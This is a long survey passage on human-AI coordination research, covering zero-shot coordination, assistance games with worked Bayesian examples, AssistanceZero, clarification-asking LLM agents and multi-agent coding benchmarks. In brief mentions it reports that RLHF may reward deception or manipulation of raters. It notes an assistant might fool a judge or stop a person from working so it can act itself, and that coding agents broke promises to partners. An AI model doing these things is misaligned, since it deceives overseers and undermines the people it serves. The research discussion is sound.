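Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, obtained less favourable results for Jha and colleagues' method when they paired independently trained agents with each other. Its agents averaged 52 points in Counter Circuit, compared with 107 for agents from Fictitious Co-Play, and also scored lower in two of the other three kitchens reported. This may be because agents trained across many kitchens can still prefer different conventions, as Zhang and colleagues found.

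### Partners with human limits, and partners that adapt

Researchers can also make artificial partners more humanlike without recording people doing the task. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) based its artificial partners on figures from published experiments on human reactions and perception. The study used Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land gently on a pad. One player fires the main engine and the other fires the side thrusters, so neither can land the craft alone.

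Each simulated partner takes an average of 140 to 190 milliseconds to notice a change and press a key, then must wait another 120 to 150 milliseconds before its next action. It also misses small changes in speed and tilt. Simmons and colleagues gave 45 partners different limits within the human range and let each learn the game under its own limits. The differences in play therefore come from these limits, so half-trained copies are not needed.

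In a pilot, 20 people played the game alone. The limited agents came closer to human play than unlimited ones did on 15 of 22 measures. They pressed the side thrusters 1.6 times a second, compared with 0.9 for people and 6.1 for the unlimited agents. But people took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, more than twice as long as the limited agents, and they varied much more in how long they fired the main engine.

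The limited agents were about as useful as the alternatives as training partners. Agents that had practised with limited agents scored about the same as Fictitious Co-Play agents when both played with unfamiliar partners. When partners came from a different training procedure than the one an agent had practised with, the Fictitious Co-Play agents dropped from 280 points to 233, while the agents that had practised with limited partners rose from 203 to 267. That rise is partly because limited partners were the hardest for every type of agent to play with.

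Practice with frozen partners also teaches the agent always to follow. People adapt too, as Carroll and colleagues saw in Cramped Room, and an agent that always follows cannot lead a willing person from a poor convention to a better one. Two followers may also wait for each other indefinitely. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) therefore trained an agent with some partners that keep to one convention and others that can switch among a few. The agent cannot tell at first which kind it has met, so it learns to try a better convention for a few steps and to give way if the partner does not follow.

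With adaptive partners, this agent scored 10–50% higher than agents from earlier methods when some conventions were worth more than others. With rigid partners, it scored up to 5% lower because it tested them for three to six steps, while most other agents gave way within three. In a simulated manufacturing task where every convention had a different value, it averaged 54 with adaptive partners, and Fictitious Co-Play averaged 14. Sriraman and colleagues used only artificial partners, so they did not test whether people would find an agent that keeps testing alternatives helpful or irritating.

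### Do scores with artificial partners predict scores with people?

Researchers often rank methods by cross-play because it is easy to run. They pair agents from separate training runs and compare the scores with those from self-play. Chirra and colleagues call a good result on this test necessary but not sufficient, since the agents may share habits. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) proposes a harder test that also varies the method's implementation details. This test catches more hidden habits, but it still doesn't include human partners.

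Simmons and colleagues note that researchers rarely check cross-play rankings against results with people. They have designed a study to make this comparison, in which 100 people will play alone and with each of four types of agent. They had ethical approval but had not yet run the study when they published in October 2026.

A rough comparison of earlier studies suggests that tests with artificial partners can identify a bad method but are unreliable for choosing between good ones. In Strouse and colleagues' work, tests with a cloned person and with real people both ranked Fictitious Co-Play first, and both ranked practice with a cloned person above self-play. Chaudhary and colleagues' results were less consistent. GOAT clearly beat Liang and colleagues' method in both kitchens when the partner was a cloned person, but in only one with real people. In Kang and colleagues' cross-play tests,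 Fictitious Co-Play scored well ahead of Jha and colleagues' method in Counter Circuit. Yet when Jha and colleagues tested with people in that kitchen and Coordination Ring, their agent outscored population-trained ones. The two teams trained their agents differently, so this mismatch is only suggestive.

Several of the newest methods have not been tested with people. In 2026, Kang and colleagues tested their agents with 40 people and Zhang and colleagues with 73, but Simmons, Sriraman and Chirra and their colleagues paired theirs only with artificial partners. The studies with people also covered short encounters, with one-minute games in both Strouse and colleagues' study and Kang and colleagues', so they provide little evidence about how a partnership develops over weeks.

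### What happens in larger tasks

Strouse and colleagues warned that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool of training partners. Kang and colleagues' results with four agents support the warning. The agents start in the middle of a grid and have to reach four different destinations, which can be assigned in 24 equally good ways. With ten agents and ten destinations, there would be more than 3.6 million. Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged 987 points with their own copies but only 236 with agents from separate training runs.

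Kang and colleagues' own method averaged 957 with agents from separate runs. It penalises a training partner for approaching a chosen state of the game, such as standing on a certain square, so the partner has to find another way to do the job. Changing that state produces a new partner each time. Variety can therefore still work in a larger task if training produces it systematically, though four agents on a five-by-five grid are a small test.

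Hidden information is harder to deal with. In the kitchens where each chef sees only its surroundings, Fictitious Co-Play agents from separate runs averaged 1 to 46 points, depending on the kitchen, while the programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote averaged 137 to 211. Chirra and colleagues gave the model no pool of partners, but it had learned from a vast amount of human writing, so its success is poor evidence that agents can do without human data.

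People who play Hanabi often agree beforehand on what their hints will mean. Chirra and colleagues also gave language models a written description of one such convention, and the models' programs worked better with a bot that follows it than agents from existing coordination methods did. If people already share a convention and can write it down, an agent does not have to discover it by practicing with thousands of unfamiliar partners.

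### A pool of partners as a human model

A pool of training partners is already a broad and vague model of human behavior, a guess at the range of things a person might do. Fictitious Co-Play treats every partner in the pool as equally likely. During the game, the agent narrows the guess by watching how its partner plays.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) made this process explicit in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*. Their agent, TALENTS, learns a model of its partners from simulated training data, none of which came from people. It sorts the ways of playing in that data into types. During a game, it checks which type best predicts its partner's next move and plays accordingly. An earlier paper on the same agent, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), reports that TALENTS outscored both Liang and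 colleagues' method and a best response to a population in a test with 119 people.

An agent can learn from human data which partners it is likely to meet. The person in the corridor, for example, keeps left 70% of the time. An agent trained with partners of whom half keep left and half keep right has no reason to prefer either side at the first meeting, so it averages 0.5 points if it picks one at random. An agent with recordings of this person would keep left and average 0.7. Over many meetings, the first agent can catch up by watching the person. Human data is therefore most useful when an encounter is short or a first mistake would have serious consequences.

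Giving the partners in the pool equal weight is also an assumption about people. Sriraman and colleagues assume that an unfamiliar partner is equally likely to follow any convention, but 20 of the 25 people in Sarkar and colleagues' study mostly followed the same one, a pattern that only human data could have revealed.

The DeepMind team's claim that varied partners are enough has held up well in small games where both players can see everything. Several hundred people have now played with agents trained only with artificial partners, and the best of these agents have repeatedly outperformed those trained with a model that imitates people. The evidence does not cover tasks where people share conventions that an agent is unlikely to invent, or where the agent does not know how the team scores. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward and does not infer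 what people want, so more varied partners will not correct a reward that poorly matches how people approach the task.

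## How can an agent work out what a person wants while helping?

In Overcooked, every agent knew that a soup was worth 20 points, but most assistants start work without knowing exactly what the person wants. When a programmer asks for a faster login page, a coding agent has to work out what "faster" means while it helps, using what the programmer says and does. Researchers often study this problem as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows at the start.

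### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches a person act and infers what reward the person is pursuing. They saw two problems with building assistants this way. A robot that adopted the rewards it inferred would watch someone make coffee every morning and end up wanting coffee for itself. The method also assumes that the person acts as efficiently as possible, as if alone, which rules out stopping to show the robot where the spare coffee is. They therefore defined a game for two players, with these parts:

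- S is the set of states the world can be in, such as the current contents of the code.
- A_H and A_R are the actions open to the person (H) and to the assistant (R).
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
- Θ is the set of possible goals. The actual goal, θ, is a hidden reward parameter that determines what counts as success, and only the person sees it.
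- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward, which both players receive.
- P₀ is the probability of each starting state and goal, which both players know.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

The person's policy π_H can depend on θ. The assistant's policy π_R can depend only on the states and actions so far. The best pair of policies maximises the joint expected return,

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) ],

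where the sum runs over the time steps t, and the average is over possible goals, starting states and everything left to chance. The assistant earns nothing for guessing θ as such. It has a reason to learn about the goal only where knowing more would lead to a better result.

### From a game to a decision

If the designers fix a human model, π_H, the person becomes part of the assistant's environment. The game is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent chooses actions without seeing the full state. The hidden part is θ, and the solution is the best response to the chosen human model.

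The agent keeps a belief b(θ), a probability for each possible goal. After the person takes an action a_H in state s, the agent updates it by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × π_H(a_H | s, θ).

The human model supplies the second factor, so it determines what each action is evidence for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the assistant needs to remember only the current state and this belief to play its part in an optimal pair of policies.

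Without a fixed human model, the designers have to choose a strategy for the person as well as the agent. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows how quickly the number of possible strategies grows, because each one has to name an action for every possible goal. With 5 actions and 10 goals, there are 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, ways to do this at each step. Researchers have made progress on some versions of the full problem. For instance, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that the same two players repeat many times.

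Suppose an office assistant has to prepare one of two reports for a manager. Report A covers sales and report B covers complaints, and past experience puts the probabilities at 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The manager then opens the complaints file. According to the agent's human model, the manager would do this with probability 0.2 when wanting A and 0.7 when wanting B. The agent's belief in B becomes

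(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.7.

Preparing B pays 10 if B is right and −15 if it is wrong. If q is the agent's belief in B, preparing B pays on average

10q − 15(1 − q) = 25q − 15,

which is 2.5 at q = 0.7. The agent can also ask. A truthful answer lets it prepare the right report for 10 points, and the interruption costs 2, so asking nets 8. The agent should therefore ask. It should go ahead with B unasked only if 25q − 15 is more than 8, which means q above 0.92.

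Asking the manager is worthwhile in this example because the agent would act differently depending on the answer, and both players gain when it does the right thing. No rule requires it to ask. If the agent were going to prepare B whatever the manager said, it would gain nothing by asking and would lose 2 points.

If the agent could only prepare B or do nothing, Horvitz's rule would set the threshold at 15/25, or 0.6, and the agent would act at 0.7. Being able to ask raises the threshold to 0.92, so the agent should ask. If the manager is in a meeting and an interruption subtracts 9 points instead of 2, asking gains only 1 point and the threshold falls to 0.64, so the agent should prepare B without asking.

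### When the model of the person is wrong

Now suppose that the manager opens the complaints file out of habit, equally often whichever report is needed. Opening the file then says nothing about the goal, and the true probability of B stays at 0.4. The agent still uses its old human model. It is busy with another job while the manager opens the file three times, and each time it multiplies the odds on B by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. Its belief in B reaches about 0.97, which is above the threshold, so it prepares B without asking. It expects about 9 points. The real average is

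0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 15 = −5.

The agent would have asked after one observation, or after two, when its belief was 0.89. More observations made the result worse because the agent misread them all in the same way. The mistake also removed the safeguard of asking, because an agent asks only when its belief is uncertain.

An agent can protect itself by doubting its model of the human too. Suppose it gives equal weight to two models, the one above and one in which the manager opens the file half the time regardless of the goal. After the same three observations, its belief in B is only 0.70, so it asks. But this works only if the designers thought to include the second model.

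Several studies have measured how much a wrong model of the person matters. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various systematic flaws and had a program infer what they wanted. When the program knew the type of flaw, the flaw sometimes hindered the inference and sometimes helped. The program did far worse when it assumed everyone was noisily rational, meaning they choose better actions more often but make random mistakes. In one case, a short-sighted person on a grid heads for a small reward nearby because they cannot see a bigger one further off. Assuming the person is noisily rational, the program concludes that the bigger reward can't be worth much more.

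A program can also be wrong about which options a person had. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper picks a product in flashy packaging because they had no real chance to judge the cheaper one. A program that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that they value flashy packaging. In the worst case, the program can become more confident in the opposite of what the person wants.

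No human model is exact, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) proved that one can construct tiny biases in a person's behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so better human models would reliably produce better guesses about goals. As the manager's habit shows, a modest error can still do serious damage because the agent applies it again at every observation.

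### People who teach

A person who knows that the assistant is watching may act differently from someone working alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot who make paperclips and staples. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and only the person knows θ.

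Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples, and the robot starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely. A person acting as if alone would make two staples, worth 1.02 points. The robot would infer only that θ is below 0.5, take the middle of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 points, but the robot infers that they are indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person does best by making a slightly worse choice that gives the robot more information. A robot that expects people to act efficiently will therefore meet people who have good reason not to.

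A robot's model of a person can even determine whether the person can correct the robot at all. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. They can build a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the wide shape, but the robot initially assigns that a probability of only 0.25.

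A literal robot assumes that the person builds as if alone. It expects someone who wants the wide shape to place a block at the side for certain, and someone who wants the tall shape to do so half the time. After the person places a block at the side, the robot's belief in the wide shape rises to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4.

This is still below a half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain of the tall shape and completes it. Whenever the robot's initial belief in the wide shape is below a third, the person cannot prevent the wrong result.

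Lazarski and Fernández Fisac change only the human model. Their robot assumes that the person anticipates how a literal robot would react. Someone who wanted the tall shape would avoid ambiguity by starting on top, so a block at the side must mean the person wants the wide shape. The robot now builds the right shape whatever it believed at first, because the person has a clear signal for each goal.

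The risk of the new model is that a person who wants the tall shape but places the side block first, without thinking about the robot, will now get the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that other researchers have questioned such robots for this sensitivity, and reply that the person at least gains more control over the outcome. Their proof covers games in which every goal has its own signal that the person can give without losing anything, and they tested it by calculation, not with people.

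### AssistanceZero

Early assistance games had only around ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, set in a simplified version of the video game *Minecraft*. A person has to build a house on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, using ten types of block (counting air), and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The two cannot talk, so the assistant has to learn the plan only from what the person builds and breaks. The reward for each action is how much it reduces the edit distance, which is the number of blocks the players would still have to place or break to finish the house. A correct step earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1.

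Using a fixed human model, Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly based on the rewards that follow its actions. PPO could easily build a house when it knew the plan, but it learned to do almost nothing when it didn't. A step that is right with probability p earns 2p − 1 points on average, so building loses points until the assistant is right more than half the time, and an untrained assistant is right far less often than that. The reward was also noisy because it included points from the person's actions, which the assistant could influence only indirectly, so the clearest pattern to learn early in training was that building tends to lose points.

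PPO had to learn to predict the goal and to act on its predictions from the same noisy score. AssistanceZero separates the two. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. Such a search needs to know how the other player will respond and what each outcome is worth, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero's network therefore has four outputs:

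1. the assistant's own next action
2. the total reward to expect from here on
3. the type of block that the plan has at each position
4. the person's next action

During the search, the program samples the person's likely actions from the fourth output and averages the rewards over the possible plans in the third output. In training, it compares the predicted plan with the real one, so it gets a clear signal about the goal even when it has built badly. The table shows the results of 1,000 games with a simulated person, using houses that did not appear in training.

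| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the best adjustments | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

One adjustment to PPO rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

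Training PPO to predict the plan as a side task did not help, so the prediction seems to help only when the program uses it to plan. Search mattered mainly during training, since AssistanceZero did just as well with search switched off for the test. A version without memory contributed nothing, as one would expect if the assistant has to infer the goal from the person's past actions.

### Building the human model

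To build the human model, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games by five people. In half of them, an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. They compared eight models, of three kinds:

- Two models trained by reinforcement learning to build as well as possible predicted people's actions badly and worked far too fast. After three minutes they had finished about 80% of a house, compared with 25% for people.
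- Three behaviour-cloned models predicted actions well but worked too slowly, because small errors built up. After ten minutes the best of them had finished 41%, compared with 80% for people.
- Three models used a method called piKL, which searches for high-scoring moves but stays close to what a clone would do. The best of these predicted actions almost as well as the clones and finished 75% after ten minutes.

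Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with the two reward-driven models did worst, and those trained with piKL models did best. The figures in the table above come from tests with a cloned person. When the chosen piKL model played the person, AssistanceZero cut the person's actions from 245 to 179 and built 26% of the house.

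Sixteen study participants then each built the same house five times. The first was for practice. They did the other four in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant and with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. They rated the human expert's helpfulness at 4.0 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < .05 on a one-sided test). The way AssistanceZero learned from corrections impressed several participants. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

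The study was small, and the participants could see the plan as a transparent outline in the game. They knew exactly what they wanted, as an assistance game assumes. A harder test would involve people who cannot yet say what they want, which Lou and colleagues say is a common difficulty.

### The case against training on ratings

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's responses and training makes the preferred kind more likely. They make two main objections to RLHF. It may reward deception or manipulation, because raters can approve of unhelpful work that looks good. It also does little to encourage a question that would help two messages later, because raters usually judge one response at a time.

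In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's actual goal, whether or not the person is pleased. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how this could work for language models. Each message would be an action, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another, given the description, would judge at the end whether the assistant had done the task. An assistant that fooled the user into thinking the task was done would still score badly. For coding, θ could be a set of tests hidden from the user, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user would miss.

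This mostly shifts the problem. The assistant might learn to fool the judge instead, and somebody has to write task descriptions that capture what people care about. The experiment compared AssistanceZero with two imitation-based methods that resemble earlier stages of language model training, but not with RLHF itself. RLHF was hard to apply in *Minecraft* because people can't easily tell whether a single action, such as a step to the left, was helpful.

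The more basic objection is that AssistanceZero depends on its human model. It learns a best response to a simulated builder, so it helps real people only as far as they resemble that builder. Laidlaw and colleagues accept that an accurate human model is essential. They found that a poor model produces a worse assistant, but that 18 recorded games were enough to make a useful model. However, the builders in those games were all copying a visible plan, which made them easier to predict than a language model's users.

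### Assistance games for language models

In 2026, several groups put parts of this idea into practice with language models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats a conversation as an assistance game and presents an assistant called REVOIR, which needs no extra training. Each time REVOIR has to choose between asking and acting, it makes the calculation from the report example.

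In a test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR uses a language model to list five things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation so far. The model then drafts five questions for the assistant to ask. For each question, it simulates how a user with each intention would answer, updates the scores and estimates how good the assistant's final response would be. After subtracting a penalty for long messages, REVOIR asks the question with the highest estimate only if that estimate is higher than the one for responding immediately.

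In a second test, the assistant planned cooking tasks in a simulated home for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. Even an assistant that always asked did about 6 percentage points worse than REVOIR.

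REVOIR also takes into account that people can correct a response. In one set of tests with ambiguous questions, it asked an average of 5.6 questions per conversation when its response was final. When the user could correct the response, it asked an average of 2.6 questions and the user made 1.3 corrections, with about the same quality of answer. Ordinary assistants did not adapt like this. They generally asked fewer questions when given more time to reason, probably because they spent that time improving an answer to the question as they had already understood it.

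Some assistants avoided the choice. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions of the film. Such answers scored higher than those from methods that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalise length. Covering every meaning works for a trivia question, but an agent that has to change a database in one of two ways must choose between them.

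All the users in these tests were language models. To check them against human judgement, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people read logged conversations. The people agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases. The researchers also tested REVOIR with a wrong human model, by having the user brush off a fifth of its questions, which its model did not account for. REVOIR still gave the best answers when its response was final. But random brush-offs are a mild error, because they carry no information about the goal and, unlike the manager's habit, do not push the agent towards the wrong one.

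Training with simulated users comes closer to what Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) took users' goals from real conversations and had language models play those users. It then trained assistants by reinforcement learning, with a judge that was given each user's goal. It warns that an assistant may adapt too closely to the simulated users and do worse with real people, an objection that also applies to AssistanceZero.

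### How well language models identify goals

Language models can often infer much of what a person wants, but they also tend to add goals the person does not have, which would lead an assistant to do unwanted work. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), models were given a person's plan for a task and had to name all of the person's goals, including unstated ones. The best results came from Alibaba's Qwen in a task with planetary rovers, where it found 88% of all the goals and 75% of the unstated ones. An answer counted as correct only if it was complete and contained nothing extra. Models could find most of the goals and still get many answers wrong, possibly because they included extra ones.

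People find the task hard too. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), 50 people acted as the assistant, questioning a simulated shopper for up to 15 turns and then ranking 15 products. Their first choice was the product the shopper wanted in 48% of sessions, ranging from 18% for travel mugs to 67% for antacids and dog treats, though each kind of product had only about ten sessions. Asking therefore may not reveal what the person wants, although the report example assumed it would. If the agent were still wrong a quarter of the time after the manager answered, asking would be worth 10 × 0.75 − 15 × 0.25 − 2, or about 1.8 points, and the agent would do better to prepare B at once.

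A person's goals can also change during the work, but θ is fixed in the standard game. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) uses a POMDP in which the user may add a detail, revise one or switch to a different task at any turn. An agent that assumes a fixed goal treats such a change as weak evidence against its current belief. In the report example, an agent that gives B a probability of 0.97 would need three equally strong observations in the other direction to get back to 0.4.

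### Helping without guessing the goal

An agent can avoid these difficulties by helping in ways that would be useful whatever the person wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to do this without inferring a goal. The assistant learns to write the longest piece of code to which a language model assigns a high enough probability, and then stop. It fills in the routine parts and leaves the design decisions to the person. In the report example, such an agent might prepare the title page and the tables that both reports share.

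The method still needs a human model, but a much less demanding one, which predicts what the person would write next. How much effort it can save depends on how predictable the work is. One of the imitation-based assistants in *Minecraft* similarly acted only when it was confident about what the builder would do next. It saved the simulated builder about 5 actions out of 245, while AssistanceZero, which guessed at the builder's plan, saved 66.

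## How can an agent model other machines, and what people believe about it?

An agent's partner may be another AI system that follows someone else's instructions. A human partner forms beliefs about the agent and acts on them, so the agent's behaviour affects the actions it has to predict.

Researchers studied how agents could work with unfamiliar machines well before language models. In 2010, Peter Stone and three colleagues named this problem ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to help teammates it has never met, with no prior agreement on who does what. In "Machine Theory of Mind" (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the moves of unfamiliar agents in small grid worlds. The network based its predictions on the current game and a summary of how the agent had behaved in earlier ones. It could even predict that an agent would head for an object's old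 position if the object had moved while the agent couldn't see it.

### Updating the model during the work

An agent that uses its own policy as its partner model, as self-play agents in effect do, mispredicts partners whose habits or abilities differ from its own. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a common alternative in ad hoc teamwork, which is to model the partner as one of a set of types, each with its own policy. The agent gives each type a starting probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each of the partner's actions, as an assistant does with possible goals. It then plans its response.

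Suppose a kitchen partner has mostly been chopping, so the agent gives a probability of 0.8 to "chopping" and 0.2 to "plating". The partner then steps towards the plates, which a plating partner would do with probability 0.8 and a chopping partner with probability 0.1. The probability of "plating" becomes

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67.

After a second step in the same direction, it is about 0.94, and the agent should leave the plates to its partner and start chopping.

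An agent can have the right estimate and still fail to act on it. Agents that use a language model to plan often choose a skill that takes many steps, such as fetching and chopping a vegetable, and don't stop until they finish. By then the partner may have switched to the same job. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can interrupt itself. It estimates the partner's current skill with the update above, and predicts how the partner would perform each skill from how it would do so itself. It stops and replans only if the partner's recent actions were improbable under a stable, confident estimate. It checks this before updating the estimate, because the update might make the same actions look probable.

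Goel and colleagues tested the agent with 12 artificial partners in three kitchens. In the most open kitchen, it identified the partner's skill correctly 79% of the time, compared with 78% for an existing language-model planner without the interruption rule. But when the estimate was right, the existing planner chose or continued an unsuitable skill 41% of the time, compared with 20% for the new agent. The new agent did better mainly because it acted on its estimate sooner.

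Replanning constantly would also keep an agent up to date, but each replan requires another call to a language model. The table compares four rules for when to interrupt, tested in the open kitchen with partners who preferred plating and washing.

| When the agent replans during a skill | Average score | Replans per game |
|---|---|---|
| The partner contradicts the estimate | 1,533 | 2 |
| Every ten steps | 1,490 | 43 |
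| The partner finishes a skill or picks up a relevant item | 1,510 | 169 |
| A second language model advises it | 1,480 | 119 |

With partners who preferred chopping and cooking, the agent scored 515 when it replanned every ten steps but only 337 under the selective rule, so replanning selectively sometimes lowers the score. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, including TALENTS, also outscored the new agent in the other two kitchens with every group of partners. Goel and colleagues blame the language model's planning, and they have not tested the agent with people.

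An agent may also be unable to see its partner. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that sees only a small area around itself and estimates where its hidden partner is and what the partner will do next. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it averaged 126 points with unfamiliar artificial partners, compared with 77 for GOAT, the next best method. When the researchers blanked out the estimate, the agent's score fell most with the partners that spent the most time out of view. Sixty-six people each played with the new agent, GOAT and the agent from Liang and colleagues. They scored highest with the new agent and ranked it first most often.

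### What a partner is able to do

A partner who never picks up the bulky box may prefer other work or may be unable to lift it, and the agent should plan differently in each case. What the agent learns about the partner's abilities may also apply to the next task, while what it learns about the partner's habits may not.

Tisnikar and colleagues estimate a partner's abilities by simulation. After each shared task, their method draws 500 guesses about what the partner can do, each a list of abilities marked present or absent. It simulates the task under each guess and keeps the guesses whose results resemble what happened. It then credits the partner with any ability marked present in more than half of the remaining guesses.

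In a simulated household with 20 possible abilities, the agent's estimate of what its partner could do was almost entirely correct within five tasks. At first the partner had to correct about 75% of the agent's actions. This fell below 30% for a fairly capable partner and below 5% for a very limited one. In a version of Overcooked with ten abilities, the method got 18–20% of them wrong after five tasks. The agent assigned its partner fewer impossible actions, but two of the three types of partner corrected it about as often as before. The kitchen allowed several equally good plans, and the agent could not tell from its partner's abilities which one the partner would follow.

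People were even harder to model. Fifteen people played 15 games each with some of their abilities switched off. The method got between 46% and 75% of the abilities wrong, depending on which ones were missing, because people rarely followed the single plan that it simulated for each guess. A revised version that compares each guess with up to 50 plans cut the error to between 27% and 39%. But for players who could not handle vegetables, it did little better than assuming they could do everything. Its error was 29%, while that assumption would have given an error of 30%, because these players lacked three of the ten abilities.

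### When the partner is another coding agent

Two coding agents can do worse than one, even when they can describe their plans to each other in plain language. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same program. The agents work on separate copies and can exchange messages at any time. The test then merges their changes into one version, which has to pass the checks for both features. Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025, succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. In another test with 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

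The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. The messages reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines without discussing what the code should do. In one case, they divided the lines but never agreed on the parameter values that both halves needed.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, one agent clearly explained what it was doing, but the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26% communication broke down, for example when an agent did not answer a direct question. The largest group resembles the kitchen agents that identified their partner's skill and then duplicated it. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may contribute by teaching models to distrust claims they cannot check, since an agent cannot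 inspect its partner's copy of the code. Successful pairs tended to make specific commitments, such as exact line ranges.

In *CooperBench*, the agents know that they have a partner. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, studied agents that work for different developers and may not know about each other. Suppose one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and another wants the option of descending order. Each agent may rewrite the same line of code, and the two versions may work alone but fail when merged, although one line could satisfy both developers. The researchers built 85 pairs of tasks with clashing edits like these, and 70 pairs in which two pieces of code have to fit together. The table shows how often the final program met both requests.

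| Arrangement | Clashing edits | Pieces that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One Claude Opus 4.8 agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two Claude Opus 4.8 agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| One agent with both requests, average for open-weight models | 60% | 72% |
| Two unaware agents, average for open-weight models | 19% | 53% |

A single Opus 4.8 agent that could also run the tests solved 98% of the clashing pairs and all of the others, so the requests were compatible. Each paired agent usually satisfied its own developer, but not both developers. Telling an agent that another was at work did not help significantly. A message channel recovered only a small part of the loss and used more computation. The agents mostly wrote about the right things, but they read messages late or never, or agreed on a design and did not follow it.

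Coding models did far better in Chirra and colleagues' kitchens, where programs from separate runs worked together almost perfectly. Each model there had a description of the whole task and instructions to prepare for an unfamiliar partner. In a shared codebase, each agent has only its own developer's request, so it has to find out the other half of the task as well as predict its partner.

A team can fail to reach an agreement even when everyone sees the need for one. *When Agents Coordinate*, a 2026 analysis of 1,902 runs by teams of coding agents, describes a set of runs in which the code depended on a shared rule for rounding numbers. The rule affected two agents' work, but neither was responsible for it. The teams discussed rounding in all of these runs but never agreed on a rule.

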